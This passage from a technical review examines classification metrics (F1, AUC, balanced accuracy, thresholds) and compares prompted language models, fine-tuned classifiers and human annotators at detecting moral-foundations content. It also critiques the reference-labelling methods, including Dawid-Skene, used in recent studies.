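"Macro-F1" can mean several things. Some researchers average the F1 of the positive and negative classes, as in the tables above. Others average the F1 of several labels, such as the five foundations. Opitz describes another formula with the same name, which averages precision and recall over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. Scores from the two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5. A team in the ValueEval'23 competition trained and validated its system without realising that the organisers used the second formula. In 42 papers on recent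 language processing competitions, Opitz found that macro-F1 was the most common metric. Nearly three-quarters of the papers gave no reason for their choice of metric or remarked only that it was standard.

The AUC measures how well a classifier's scores separate the two classes. It can be high for a rare label even when precision is poor, so some researchers call it misleading for rare labels. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reject this criticism in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, since a rare class can be well separated. But they say that even a very high AUC can't show that a model is useful, because the AUC doesn't reflect how harmful each kind of error is.

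### The threshold that maximises F1

The rule about extra flags also determines which threshold gives a classifier its highest F1. Suppose the scores are calibrated, so that 30% of texts with a score of 0.3 are moral, and a researcher flags texts one by one, starting with the highest score. Since each text's score is its probability of being moral, flagging it raises the expected F1 as long as the score is greater than half the F1 reached so far. F1 starts low and climbs as the scores drop, until the next text's score equals half of F1. The best threshold is therefore half the best F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved this result in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the best threshold can't exceed 0.5.

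In an invented example, a classifier gives 1,000 texts calibrated scores. Fifty texts score 0.8, 100 score 0.4, 100 score 0.2, and 750 score 0.02. Because the scores are calibrated, 40 + 40 + 20 + 15 = 115 of the texts are moral.

| Lowest score flagged | Texts flagged | Moral texts among them | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 150 | 80 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
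| 0.2 | 250 | 100 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 0.02 | 1,000 | 115 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

F1 is highest with a threshold of 0.30, half the best F1 of 0.60, which flags the texts scored 0.4 but not those scored 0.2. Accuracy is highest with a threshold of 0.5, which does not flag the texts scored 0.4. Balanced accuracy is highest with a threshold equal to the prevalence, 11.5%, which also flags the texts scored 0.2. All three rows come from the same classifier, so they have the same AUC.

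Rare labels are often hard to predict, so their best F1 tends to be low. The threshold that maximises F1 is half the best F1, so it tends to be low too. If the best F1 for sanctity is 0.4, a researcher who maximises F1 will flag every text with at least a 20% chance of expressing sanctity, and up to four in five of the flags near that threshold will be wrong. In the extreme case, a classifier has learned nothing and gives every text the same score, p, which is the label's frequency. Flagging every text then gives an F1 of 2p / (1 + p). Since p is always more than half of that, flagging every text maximises F1, however rare the label.

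Lipton and colleagues ran into this problem when they assigned 26,853 subject terms to medical articles and chose thresholds to maximise macro-F1. Their classifier had learned almost nothing about some rare terms, such as "Platypus". The threshold for that term was 0.0002, so the classifier assigned it to more than a third of the test articles. Such a failure barely lowers macro-F1, because each label is a tiny part of the average. The same problem can affect moral labels. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, found that a threshold chosen for macro-F1 produced 28% too many mentions of human values.

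The threshold that maximises F1 is low only compared with 0.5. For a rare label, it is usually higher than the threshold that maximises balanced accuracy, as in the invented example. Holzmann (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, proved that as a class becomes vanishingly rare, the classifier with the best possible F1 finds very few of its members or none. The same is true of MCC and kappa.

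The rule needs calibrated scores, and many classifiers don't produce them. In one of Baygin and colleagues' simulations, the threshold with the highest F1 on the validation data was 0.568. In practice, researchers usually try many thresholds on labelled texts and keep the best one. This works whether or not the scores are calibrated, but it can choose a threshold that is far from optimal when the label is rare. Lipton and colleagues simulated a classifier whose scores carried no information about the label, for which the optimal threshold flags everything. When the label was rare, the threshold that scored best on the sample often flagged only a small fraction of the cases, even when the sample contained a million cases.

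### When F1 is a reasonable choice

F1 comes from research on document search, where ignoring true negatives is an advantage. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure*, give the examples of irrelevant documents that a search engine doesn't return and legitimate payments that a fraud detector doesn't flag. There may be millions of these, and a score shouldn't improve just because another million are added. The same applies to a researcher collecting appeals to loyalty from a large stream of posts. Hand and colleagues also suggest a version of F1 that is easier to interpret, F1 / (2 − F1), which is the share of correct flags among all texts that are either positive or flagged. For the original loyalty labeller, this measure is 70 out of 190, or 37%. It always ranks labellers in the same order as F1.

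F1 also has an advantage over the ordinary average of precision and recall. If 5% of texts are positive, flagging every text gives a precision of 0.05 and a recall of 1. The average is 0.53, which looks respectable, while F1 is 0.10. Piérard and colleagues show that F1 meets formal conditions for ranking classifiers sensibly and that the ordinary average does not. They also show that F1 is rarely the best compromise between ranking by precision and ranking by recall. A weighted version of F1 usually comes closer, but the right weight depends on the classifiers and the data.

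F1 is much harder to justify for a label like "any moral content", where texts without moral content are a minority of the collection and separating them from the rest is half of the task. F1 has no term for nonmoral texts that are correctly left unflagged. With the longer prompt, Sonnet left only 75 of 210 nonmoral tweets unflagged, down from 143.

Researchers also can't choose how F1 weighs the two errors against each other. A researcher who considers a missed text four times as bad as a false alarm should flag any text with at least a 20% chance of being moral, in every collection. But the cut-off that maximizes F1 depends on how well the classifier does on all the other texts. A post with a 25% chance of being moral would be flagged in a collection where the best possible F1 is 0.4, but not in one where it is 0.6.

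Van Calster and colleagues give a medical example of how this can mislead. In 894 women, they tested a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often recommend more extensive surgery when that chance is at least 10%, because they consider missing a cancer far worse than an unnecessary operation. The model had underestimated the risk. After the researchers corrected its probabilities, more women passed the 10% threshold and the model missed fewer cancers, but its F1 got worse. F1 had been 0.82 before the correction, so the extra flags could have raised it only if more than 41% of them were right. Van Calster and colleagues also reviewed 32 measures, testing whether correct probabilities give the best expected score and whether the measure either leaves out the consequences of errors entirely or weighs them properly. F1 was the only measure that failed both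 tests.

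## Do prompted language models make more errors than fine-tuned classifiers?

Prompted LLMs make more errors than a fine-tuned classifier on the corpus used to train the classifier. On other texts, the two perform about equally well, and on some the LLM does better.

Fine-tuned classifiers clearly outperformed older methods before anyone compared them with recent LLMs. Until a few years ago, most researchers detected moral foundations by counting words from a dictionary. Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier, Mformer, on nine-tenths of the texts in three corpora and tested it on the rest. Its AUC was between 0.83 and 0.85 for every foundation. Logistic regression, a much simpler model, reached 0.76 to 0.81 when trained on the same texts, and word counts did worse than that. Of the three corpora, Mformer did best on tweets, with an AUC as high as 0.91, and worst on news sentences, at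 0.71 to 0.75. On four outside datasets, its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.95.

### The July 2025 comparison

In *The Moral Gap*, Skórski and Landowska compared five prompted LLMs with a newer classifier. Their reference labels came from the MFTC and the MFRC under the inclusive rule, which counts a text as positive if at least one annotator marked it. The classifier was DeBERTa, a small Microsoft language model, which they fine-tuned in two ways. The in-domain version trained on four-fifths of a corpus and labelled the rest. The out-of-domain version trained on one whole corpus and labelled the other. The table gives the FPR and then the FNR, in percent, for both versions of DeBERTa and for three of the LLMs with a simple prompt.

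| Corpus and foundation | DeBERTa, in-domain | DeBERTa, out-of-domain | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter: care | 11.5 / 24.4 | 25.2 / 26.1 | 29.5 / 29.8 | 33.9 / 25.4 | 25.1 / 44.7 |
| Twitter: fairness | 11.1 / 23.2 | 31.7 / 28.6 | 20.4 / 28.7 | 19.7 / 32.2 | 12.8 / 73.4 |
| Twitter: loyalty | 15.9 / 26.7 | 22.8 / 46.0 | 7.1 / 71.1 | 8.3 / 67.6 | 9.4 / 88.0 |
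| Twitter: authority | 20.4 / 17.3 | 20.5 / 39.5 | 13.6 / 55.3 | 13.9 / 58.3 | 20.1 / 60.3 |
| Twitter: sanctity | 13.8 / 26.2 | 34.0 / 27.1 | 8.0 / 67.4 | 9.5 / 64.6 | 9.7 / 83.9 |
| Reddit: care | 21.7 / 15.6 | 26.5 / 23.4 | 15.5 / 35.9 | 19.2 / 31.6 | 13.7 / 47.7 |
| Reddit: fairness | 27.5 / 21.5 | 36.8 / 26.6 | 26.4 / 38.7 | 20.1 / 49.3 | 12.5 / 76.5 |
| Reddit: loyalty | 19.4 / 20.2 | 24.3 / 35.7 | 9.1 / 58.4 | 10.0 / 53.5 | 5.2 / 89.2 |
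| Reddit: authority | 27.6 / 13.7 | 28.0 / 29.7 | 14.3 / 52.3 | 14.4 / 57.3 | 14.6 / 62.3 |
| Reddit: sanctity | 29.3 / 13.1 | 28.3 / 25.8 | 6.7 / 69.5 | 6.4 / 69.5 | 6.0 / 90.3 |

The main finding is that the LLMs missed most texts expressing the loyalty or sanctity foundation. Across both corpora, the five models missed between 53.5% and 90.3% of these texts, while in-domain DeBERTa missed between 13.1% and 26.7%. The other two LLMs, Claude Haiku 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini, also missed more than two-thirds. The inclusive rule is part of the reason.

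The LLMs are much better at detecting that a tweet is moral than at identifying its specific foundations. On the "any" label, Sonnet 4 missed 15.2% of the moral tweets, slightly fewer than in-domain DeBERTa's 17.6%. Its weakness on this label was false positives. It flagged 32.8% of the non-moral tweets, while DeBERTa flagged 7.5%. Skórski and Landowska also found that LLMs assign fewer foundations per text than the reference labels contain. A model may therefore correctly mark a tweet as moral and label it as care, but omit the loyalty label that one annotator gave it.

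Skórski and Landowska conclude that the LLMs have fundamental limitations in moral reasoning. Their main evidence is that the LLMs' results lie inside the classifier's curves, which they take as proof that thresholds do not explain the gap. But the LLMs also produce fewer false positives. For loyalty and sanctity, the LLMs' false positive rate is 5.2% to 16.0%, compared with 13.8% to 29.3% for in-domain DeBERTa. Some of the difference in false negative rates must therefore come from where each labeller's threshold lies.

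### Two thresholds in one row

DeBERTa's published results can mislead readers who compare it with the LLMs. For authority on Reddit, the study reports an FNR of 13.7% and a recall of 63.8% for in-domain DeBERTa. That recall implies an FNR of 36.2%, so the row must combine results from two thresholds. The same mismatch affects 20 of DeBERTa's 24 rows. The LLMs' rows are consistent because each LLM has only one operating point.

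Skórski and Landowska do not explain how they chose their thresholds. For authority, the average of FPR and FNR is 21% at the threshold behind the published error rates and 24% at the threshold behind the published precision and recall, but F1 is higher at the second threshold (0.59 against about 0.57). They seem to have used the threshold with the lowest average error for the FPR and FNR columns and the one with the highest F1 for the rest.

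The row combines DeBERTa results from different thresholds. It shows DeBERTa missing 14% of the comments about authority and 55% of its flags being right, but no single threshold achieves both. When DeBERTa misses 14%, about 43% of its flags are right, and when 55% are right, it misses 36%. The row therefore shows DeBERTa at its best on each measure, while each LLM is scored on every measure using the same answers.

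In this case the correction favors the classifier. By the published error rates, DeBERTa has a much lower FNR than Sonnet 3.7 but nearly twice the FPR, so neither is better on both. Calculating DeBERTa's FPR from its precision, its recall and the prevalence of authority gives about 12% at its second threshold, which is lower than Sonnet 3.7's 14.3%. DeBERTa's FNR at that threshold is also lower (36.2% against 52.3%).

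The out-of-domain rows need more caution. If Skórski and Landowska used the test labels to pick those thresholds, they partly fitted DeBERTa's thresholds to a corpus that was supposed to be new to it. A researcher with an unlabelled collection could not choose a threshold that way and would probably get worse results.

### Are the LLMs inside the curve?

The two thresholds give two points on each DeBERTa curve, which is enough for a rough test of the claim. In-domain DeBERTa passes this test. All 50 LLM results (five models, five foundations and two corpora) fall below the straight lines that join DeBERTa's two points to each other and to the corners of the ROC plot. For fairness on Twitter, in-domain DeBERTa has both a lower FPR than Sonnet 4 (11.1% against 19.7%) and a lower FNR (23.2% against 32.2%).

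Still, the gap is smaller than the FNRs suggest. Sonnet 4 misses 69.5% of sanctity comments on Reddit and in-domain DeBERTa misses 13.1%, a difference of 56 points. If a user raised DeBERTa's threshold until its FPR matched Sonnet 4's 6.4%, DeBERTa's AUC of 0.859 implies that it would miss about half of the sanctity comments, assuming its scores for comments with and without sanctity follow equally wide bell curves. Roughly two-thirds of the 56 points would then come from the threshold, and the rest from DeBERTa's better separation of the two kinds of comment.

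The claim doesn't hold for fairness on Twitter when Sonnet 3.7 is compared with out-of-domain DeBERTa. The two models miss nearly the same share of tweets that express fairness (28.7% for Sonnet 3.7 and 28.6% for DeBERTa), but Sonnet 3.7 has a lower false positive rate (20.4% compared with 31.7%). In 1,000 tweets of which 359 express fairness, Sonnet 3.7 would make about 72 fewer false positives.

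For authority on Twitter, out-of-domain DeBERTa still has higher balanced accuracy than Sonnet 3.7, at 70% against 66%. This comparison favours DeBERTa if its threshold was the best one for balanced accuracy, since nobody tuned Sonnet's. If we again assume equally wide curves, Sonnet 3.7's single point converts to an AUC of 0.75, the same as DeBERTa's measured AUC.

*MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It derives scores from the probabilities GPT-4o-mini assigns to each answer. The next table shows the AUC averaged over the five foundations. The Sonnet 4 figures are estimates from its yes-or-no answers, and the others are calculated from scores.

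| Labeller | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, in-domain | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| DeBERTa, out-of-domain | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted (estimate) | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Both LLMs rank texts about as well as a classifier trained on another corpus, but clearly less well than one trained on the same corpus. The results in the two LLM rows agree, which is reassuring because the methods have different weaknesses.

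GPT-4o-mini's result is surprising, however, because it was one of the weakest models in *The Moral Gap*, where it found only 10.8% of the loyalty comments on Reddit, with an FPR of 5.2%. Chen and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.82 for the same model, foundation and corpus. If the scores for loyalty comments and other comments follow normal curves of equal width, a labeller with that AUC would find about 37% of the loyalty comments at the same FPR. A strict threshold alone therefore cannot explain the poor result in *The Moral Gap*, and the different prompts are a likely cause.

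### What a classifier learns from its own corpus

DeBERTa's lead over Sonnet 3.7 shrinks when the classifier is trained on a different corpus from the one it is tested on. Averaged over the five foundations, balanced accuracy on Twitter is 81% for in-domain DeBERTa, 70% for out-of-domain DeBERTa and 67% for Sonnet 3.7. On Reddit the figures are 79%, 71% and 67%. Training on the other corpus removes about four-fifths of DeBERTa's lead on Twitter and two-thirds on Reddit.

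Some of what DeBERTa loses is information about how one group of annotators labels text. Ren and colleagues showed that these habits are regular enough to learn. In-domain DeBERTa is trained and tested on labels from the same people. An LLM receives at most a short description of each foundation, so it cannot take into account that, for example, these annotators often count complaints about politicians as authority.

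Labelling habits can also differ a great deal between teams. Yeste and Rosso describe a corpus of news articles and party manifestos in nine languages, where a separate team labelled each language using shared guidelines. The annotators found a human value in 30% of the French and English sentences and 86% of the Hebrew ones. The texts differ too, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

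The four-fifths and two-thirds are upper limits on the effect of such habits, because the Twitter and Reddit corpora also differ in other ways. The tweets date from 2010 to 2017 and the comments from 2020 and 2021, and they cover different topics. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) tested classifiers across the two corpora and describes the results as encouraging, but warns that any such test should account for the different periods.

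The label schemes also differ. "Thin morality" is the most common label in the Reddit corpus after "non-moral", according to *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (2025). The Twitter annotators did not have this label, so a classifier trained on tweets may assign a foundation to thin-morality comments, which would add to its false positives. To separate the effect of annotators' habits from the effects of topic and label scheme, researchers would need two teams to label the same texts under the same scheme.

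Psychologists wrote short vignettes that were each meant to violate one particular foundation, such as a politician using tax money to extend his home (fairness), so the labels depend less on annotators' habits. Chen and colleagues found that prompted GPT-4o-mini had an average AUC of 0.96 on these vignettes, against 0.81 for Mformer. This fits the idea that LLMs apply the theory, while classifiers reproduce their annotators' judgments. But the vignettes have been public since 2015, so GPT-4o-mini may have been trained on them, perhaps with their labels.

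### Comparisons with tuned thresholds and fine-tuned LLMs

Researchers can also fine-tune an LLM. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on between 50 and 30,000 of Mformer's training examples and tested it on four outside datasets. Training on 50 or 300 examples often made the model worse than prompting alone, especially for loyalty and sanctity. With 30,000 examples, it beat Mformer in 17 of 20 combinations of dataset and foundation, but the prompted model without fine-tuning was the best of all in 12 of the 20. Training on one set of corpora evidently reduced the model's ability to label other kinds of text.

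*Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, September 2026) is the most recent broad comparison. Its system, CHARM, is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open LLM from Meta. Fu and Rizoiu trained it on 30% of the training texts in Mformer's three corpora and on the multilingual tweets in *MFTCXplain*, in which annotators had highlighted the words behind their labels. CHARM also uses dictionary scores for seven kinds of cooperation, such as helping family or returning favours, and an estimate of whether the text is hateful.

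The table shows the AUC of CHARM and the models compared with it. Mformer and CHARM were trained on texts from the first three datasets but not the last five.

| Dataset | Mformer | CHARM | GPT-4o-mini, prompted | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets (MFTC) | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 | – |
| Reddit comments (MFRC) | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.80 | – |
| News (eMFD) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.68 | – |
| Debate arguments | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
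| Everyday social norms | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Moral rules behind chatbot replies | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Psychologists' vignettes | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Brazilian Instagram comments | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.78 | – |

Fu and Rizoiu avoided the problem of unequal thresholds when they calculated F1. For every model, prompted or fine-tuned, they chose the threshold for each foundation that gave the highest F1 on the same validation texts, then applied it to the test texts. On familiar corpora, the fine-tuned classifiers still had the higher F1. Mformer scored 0.77 on tweets and 0.66 on Reddit comments, compared with 0.57 and 0.48 for prompted GPT-4o-mini. But on three of the five outside datasets, GPT-4o-mini had a higher F1 than both Mformer and CHARM. Better thresholds for the LLM would therefore not have reversed the result of *The Moral Gap*, nor would the classifier gain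 a general lead on new material if its own thresholds were better.

The choice of LLM matters about as much as the choice of method. Fu and Rizoiu also prompted Qwen-32B, a larger open model from Alibaba. Its F1 on Reddit comments was 0.40, well below GPT-4o-mini's, but its F1 on the vignettes was 0.79, the highest of any model. A comparison of prompting and fine-tuning that uses one LLM and one dataset could therefore favor either method.

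Fu and Rizoiu's results only partly support their claim that the cooperation scores account for much of CHARM's performance on outside datasets. Removing the scores lowered AUC on the debate arguments from 0.87 to 0.80. On the everyday norms, it lowered F1 from 0.46 to 0.41 but raised AUC from 0.77 to 0.79, so the scores did not help CHARM rank those texts. They may have made the thresholds chosen on validation data fit the test texts better.

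In another experiment, Fu and Rizoiu left individual corpora out of CHARM's training. Without the MFTC, CHARM's AUC on MFTC tweets fell from 0.87 to 0.55, close to chance. Without the MFRC, its AUC on Reddit comments fell from 0.91 to 0.55. These drops are much larger than DeBERTa's. But leaving out the MFRC also lowered CHARM's AUC from 0.89 to 0.53 on the vignettes, which were never part of its training. Removing a corpus seems to have damaged the whole model, so the experiment cannot show how much CHARM had relied on one group's labelling habits.

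A smaller test suggests that the complete system does transfer. Three annotators labelled 100 tweets about COVID-19 without seeing CHARM's predictions, and CHARM's AUC against their majority vote was 0.84, averaged over ten virtues and vices. A few tweets could change that average noticeably, because four of the ten labels applied to six or fewer tweets.

### How old the tested models are

None of these studies measures what the best LLMs can do at the end of 2026. OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini in July 2024, and the newest model in *The Moral Gap*, Claude Sonnet 4, dates from May 2025. Much more capable models have appeared since. Later papers also use older models. Fu and Rizoiu's prompted models both date from 2024. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026), a study of human values in political texts, prompted three LLMs in May 2026, and the largest was a Mistral model from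 July 2024. Researchers often choose such models because they are cheap or can run on their own computers, but the results soon describe systems few people would choose for new work.

The few results for newer models come from different tasks or reference labels. Becker and colleagues tested GPT-5, but on recognising moralizations. In one part of *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska tested GPT-5 mini, released in August 2025. Its balanced accuracy on news segments ranged from 62% for loyalty to 78% for care. Claude Sonnet 4, an older but larger model, scored between 72% and 88% on the same segments. A newer model, particularly a small one, therefore may not label moral text better. The study did not run a fine-tuned classifier on these segments, so its results do not show whether either model would have matched one.

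## Do language models miss less moral content than human annotators do?

LLMs probably miss less moral content than a single human annotator does, mainly because they label text as moral more readily. The size of the difference is uncertain because the best-known estimate comes from a statistical method that uses each LLM's own labels to help determine which texts are moral.

In *Beyond Human Judgment*, presented in November 2025, Skorski and Landowska report that on average LLMs miss 19.4% of the texts that express a given moral foundation, while human annotators miss 52.7%. LLMs wrongly flag 16.1% of the texts that don't express it, while annotators wrongly flag 10.1%. A few months earlier, the same researchers had found in *The Moral Gap* that LLMs miss most texts about loyalty and sanctity.

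### How the study decided which texts were moral

Skorski and Landowska used the three corpora described in the first section, with 128,454 annotations of the tweets, 61,226 of the Reddit comments and 73,001 of the news segments. Three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) labelled the texts one at a time. The prompt was short, asked for true-or-false answers, and avoided wording that might make an LLM stricter or more lenient.

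To get reference labels, they used a version of a method that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for estimating observers' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Give each text a rough probability of expressing the foundation, such as the share of annotators who marked it.
2. Estimate each annotator's FPR and FNR as if those probabilities were correct.
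3. Recalculate each text's probability from its annotators' answers, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Skorski and Landowska's software fits the same kind of model, but it adjusts all the rates together instead of alternating. It starts with a weak assumption that annotators are right about 80% of the time. This assumption has the same weight as two or three answers, so a few dozen real answers outweigh it.

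Step 3 applies Bayes' rule. It starts with the odds that a random text expresses the foundation, p / (1 − p). Each yes multiplies the odds by that annotator's TPR / FPR, and each no multiplies them by FNR / (1 − FPR). Suppose 10% of texts express loyalty and three annotators each have an FNR of 50% and an FPR of 5%. The starting odds are 1 to 9, a yes multiplies them by 10, and a no multiplies them by 0.53. The table compares the resulting probabilities with the results of two simpler rules.

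| Annotators who marked the text | Inclusive rule | Majority rule | Dawid-Skene probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of 3 | No | No | 2% |
| 1 of 3 | Yes | No | 24% |
| 2 of 3 | Yes | Yes | 85% |
| 3 of 3 | Yes | Yes | 99% |

Skorski and Landowska argue that Dawid-Skene is a compromise between a majority vote and the inclusive rule. In their view, a majority vote discards subtle moral content that only some readers notice, while the inclusive rule accepts every stray mark. Dawid-Skene gives a single mark partial weight, and more if the annotator has proved reliable.

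### What the LLMs gained and what it cost

The overall averages hide large differences between the corpora. These are the means over the five foundations and, for the LLMs, over the three models, calculated from the published rates:

| Corpus | LLMs' FNR | Annotators' FNR | LLMs' FPR | Annotators' FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 15.5% | 49.5% | 17.1% | 5.8% |
| Twitter | 18.2% | 50.6% | 18.7% | 8.5% |
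| News | 23.3% | 58.4% | 12.8% | 15.5% |

Skorski and Landowska call the LLMs' false positive rate slightly higher than the annotators'. It is three times as high on Reddit and more than twice as high on Twitter. The overall gap looks small only because the annotators have the higher rate on the news corpus.

When a moral foundation is rare, an LLM's extra false positives outnumber its extra correct detections. In 1,000 Reddit comments of which 100 express loyalty, an LLM with these average rates would miss about 16 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 154 others, for a total of about 170 errors. An average annotator would miss about 50 and wrongly flag about 52, for a total of about 102. The study still ranks the LLMs above most annotators because it uses balanced accuracy, which gives the 100 loyalty comments as much weight as the 900 others.

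Most of the difference in FNR comes from how readily LLMs and annotators apply a moral label. If the equal-width assumption from the second section holds, the Reddit averages give the LLMs a d' of 1.97 and a criterion close to 0, and the annotators a d' of 1.58 and a criterion of 0.78. An annotator with the same d' but lenient enough to match the LLMs' FPR would miss about 26% of the relevant comments instead of 49.5%, which closes two-thirds of the gap. The rest would reflect the LLMs' better separation of relevant from irrelevant comments, although averaging strict and lenient annotators understates how sensitive each one is.

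Researchers also rarely rely on one annotator. If three average Reddit coders read each comment, made independent errors, and counted it as positive when any of them marked it, the study's estimates imply a combined FNR of 12% and FPR of 16%, slightly better than the average LLM on both. A positive label from an LLM is therefore about as informative as a positive label from at least one of three coders.

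*Does AI have a “better conscience” than we do?*, an article about the work from Landowska's employer, Kozminski University, treats misses as the dangerous errors and false alarms as excessive sensitivity at worst. That view is defensible for a platform looking for threats, but it doesn't suit a researcher counting how often people appeal to loyalty, because 154 false positives would distort that count far more than 50 misses.

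The LLMs did worse on the "any" label (at least one foundation). On Reddit, the annotators' balanced accuracy averaged 75%, while Sonnet 4 scored 74%, DeepSeek-V3 68% and Llama 4 Maverick 62%. In the study, DeepSeek and Llama ranked at the 14th percentile, which is last place because each LLM was ranked against the corpus's six coders. On Twitter, the annotators averaged 72%, and the LLMs scored between 68% and 77%.

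False positives that are tolerable on each foundation add up on this label, because a wrong flag on any of the five produces a false positive. Llama's FPR on Reddit ranges from 10.5% for sanctity to 28.8% for fairness. If wrong flags were independent, 66% of comments with no moral content would receive at least one at these rates, compared with 26% at the average coder's rates. Wrong flags tend to fall on the same texts, so the true figures are probably lower, but the LLMs still do worse than the coders.

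### Why the same LLM misses 54% in one study and 9% in another

The two studies differ most on individual foundations. For Sonnet 4 on Reddit comments about loyalty, Skórski and Landowska reported an FNR of 53.5% in July, measured against inclusive labels. In the later study, it was 8.7%. For sanctity, the FNR was 69.5% in July and 7.9% in the later study.

A change of labelling rule can produce a drop of this size even if the labeller never changes its answers. Take the three annotators from the example above, and add a perfect classifier that flags exactly the 100 texts out of 1,000 that truly express loyalty. The annotators' marks determine which texts count as positive:

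| Rule for a positive label | Texts labelled positive | Of these, truly about loyalty | Classifier's apparent FNR | Classifier's apparent FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one mark | 215.9 | 87.5 | 59.5% | 1.6% |
| At least two marks | 56.5 | 50.0 | 11.5% | 5.3% |
| Three marks | 12.6 | 12.5 | 0.9% | 8.9% |

Under the inclusive rule, most of the positive labels are mistakes. Each annotator wrongly marks only 5% of the 900 texts without loyalty. Because they mark different ones, 128 of these texts get at least one mark. The perfect classifier correctly leaves them unflagged, but the rule counts each one as a miss. With five annotators instead of three, the classifier's apparent FNR would rise to 68%, even though more annotators should improve the labels.

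Under the inclusive rule, the annotators even score better than the perfect classifier. Each annotator marks 95 texts, 50 correctly and 45 wrongly. Since one mark makes a text positive, none of the 45 wrong marks counts as an error. Each annotator therefore has an apparent FPR of 0% and an apparent FNR of 56%, both lower than the classifier's.

These error rates are realistic. Skorski and Landowska estimate that the average Reddit coder has a false negative rate of 52.4% and a false positive rate of 5.4% for loyalty. If annotators' errors are independent and there are enough labels, Dawid-Skene would correctly estimate the perfect classifier's error rates as near zero. This is the best reason to prefer Dawid-Skene to the inclusive rule.

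The labelling rule can't be the whole explanation, however, because Sonnet 4 also gave different answers in the two studies. Going by the July figures, it flagged about 14% of the Reddit comments for loyalty. In the later study, it flagged 19.5% of the comments without loyalty and 91.3% of those with it, so it must have flagged at least 19.5% of all comments. For sanctity, the share rose from about 9% to at least 9.5%. Changing the reference labels can't change how many comments an LLM flags. The most likely cause is a different prompt. The published figures don't show how much of the fall in FNR came from the labels rather than the new answers.

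### The LLM's own vote

Skorski and Landowska included each LLM as an additional annotator in the Dawid-Skene calculation, so the LLM's answers affected the probabilities used to judge those same answers.

In the worked example, a text that one of three annotators marked has a 24% probability of being about loyalty. An LLM with estimated false negative and false positive rates of 10% each then labels the text. If it flags the text, the probability rises to 73%, and the flag counts mostly as correct. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 3%, and the text adds almost nothing to the LLM's count of misses. When two of the three annotators marked the text, the lack of a flag from the LLM lowers the probability from 85% to 39%.

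Counting the LLM's vote alongside the human votes can be sound if all the annotators err independently and several people read each text, because the pattern of agreement among the people then shows how far to trust the LLM. An LLM that answered at random would not agree consistently with anyone, so the method would soon give its vote almost no weight.

The news corpus has too few labels for this check. It averages 1.3 labels per segment, so at least two-thirds of the segments have only one. Comparing that one person's answer with the LLM's doesn't show which is more accurate. Suppose that in 1,000 segments a reader marks 200, an LLM flags 300, and 150 are in both groups. These counts are consistent with a perfect LLM and a reader who has an FNR of 50% and an FPR of 7%, but also with a perfect reader and an LLM that has an FNR of 25% and an FPR of 19%. More readers don't help if each segment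 still has only one, so only the segments with two or more human labels can settle the question.

The human error rates for news may also overstate how much moral content people miss. Skorski and Landowska note that the corpus contains only positive labels, and annotator agreement on "any" is a perfect 1.00, so every annotation must mark some foundation. Each reader was assigned a single foundation, so a "no" for loyalty probably means only that the reader was looking for a different one. Such answers inflate the error rates if the calculation counts them as misses.

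Leaving out the news corpus changes the comparison of false positives more than the comparison of false negatives. On Reddit and Twitter together, the average false negative rate is 17% for the LLMs and 50% for the annotators. The average false positive rate is 18% for the LLMs and 7% for the annotators.

### Errors that annotators share

Dawid-Skene assumes that annotators' errors are independent given a text's true label. This is doubtful for moral text, because coders trained on the same guide to rely on explicit signals are likely to miss the same veiled appeals. Doctors face a similar problem when they compare diagnostic tests. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that every test may work less well on mild cases, and that ignoring this can bias estimates of both accuracy and prevalence.

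The study's figures suggest that the assumption that coders err independently fails on Reddit. If the average coder wrongly marks 5.4% of the comments without loyalty, and each comment has 3.4 coders who err independently, about 17% of these comments should have at least one wrong mark. But only about 11% of all comments have any loyalty mark, right or wrong. The coders with the highest false positive rates may have labelled fewer comments than the others. If they didn't, coders' wrong marks must fall on the same comments more often than they would by chance.

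Shared errors can distort the comparison in either direction. If every human coder misses a veiled moral appeal, Dawid-Skene treats the text as almost certainly non-moral. The coders' misses are not counted, and an LLM that detects the appeal is scored as making a false positive. If the coders and an LLM all label a comment about a television plot as moral because it contains a word such as "betray", the method treats their agreement as strong evidence that the comment is moral, and all of them look more accurate than they are.

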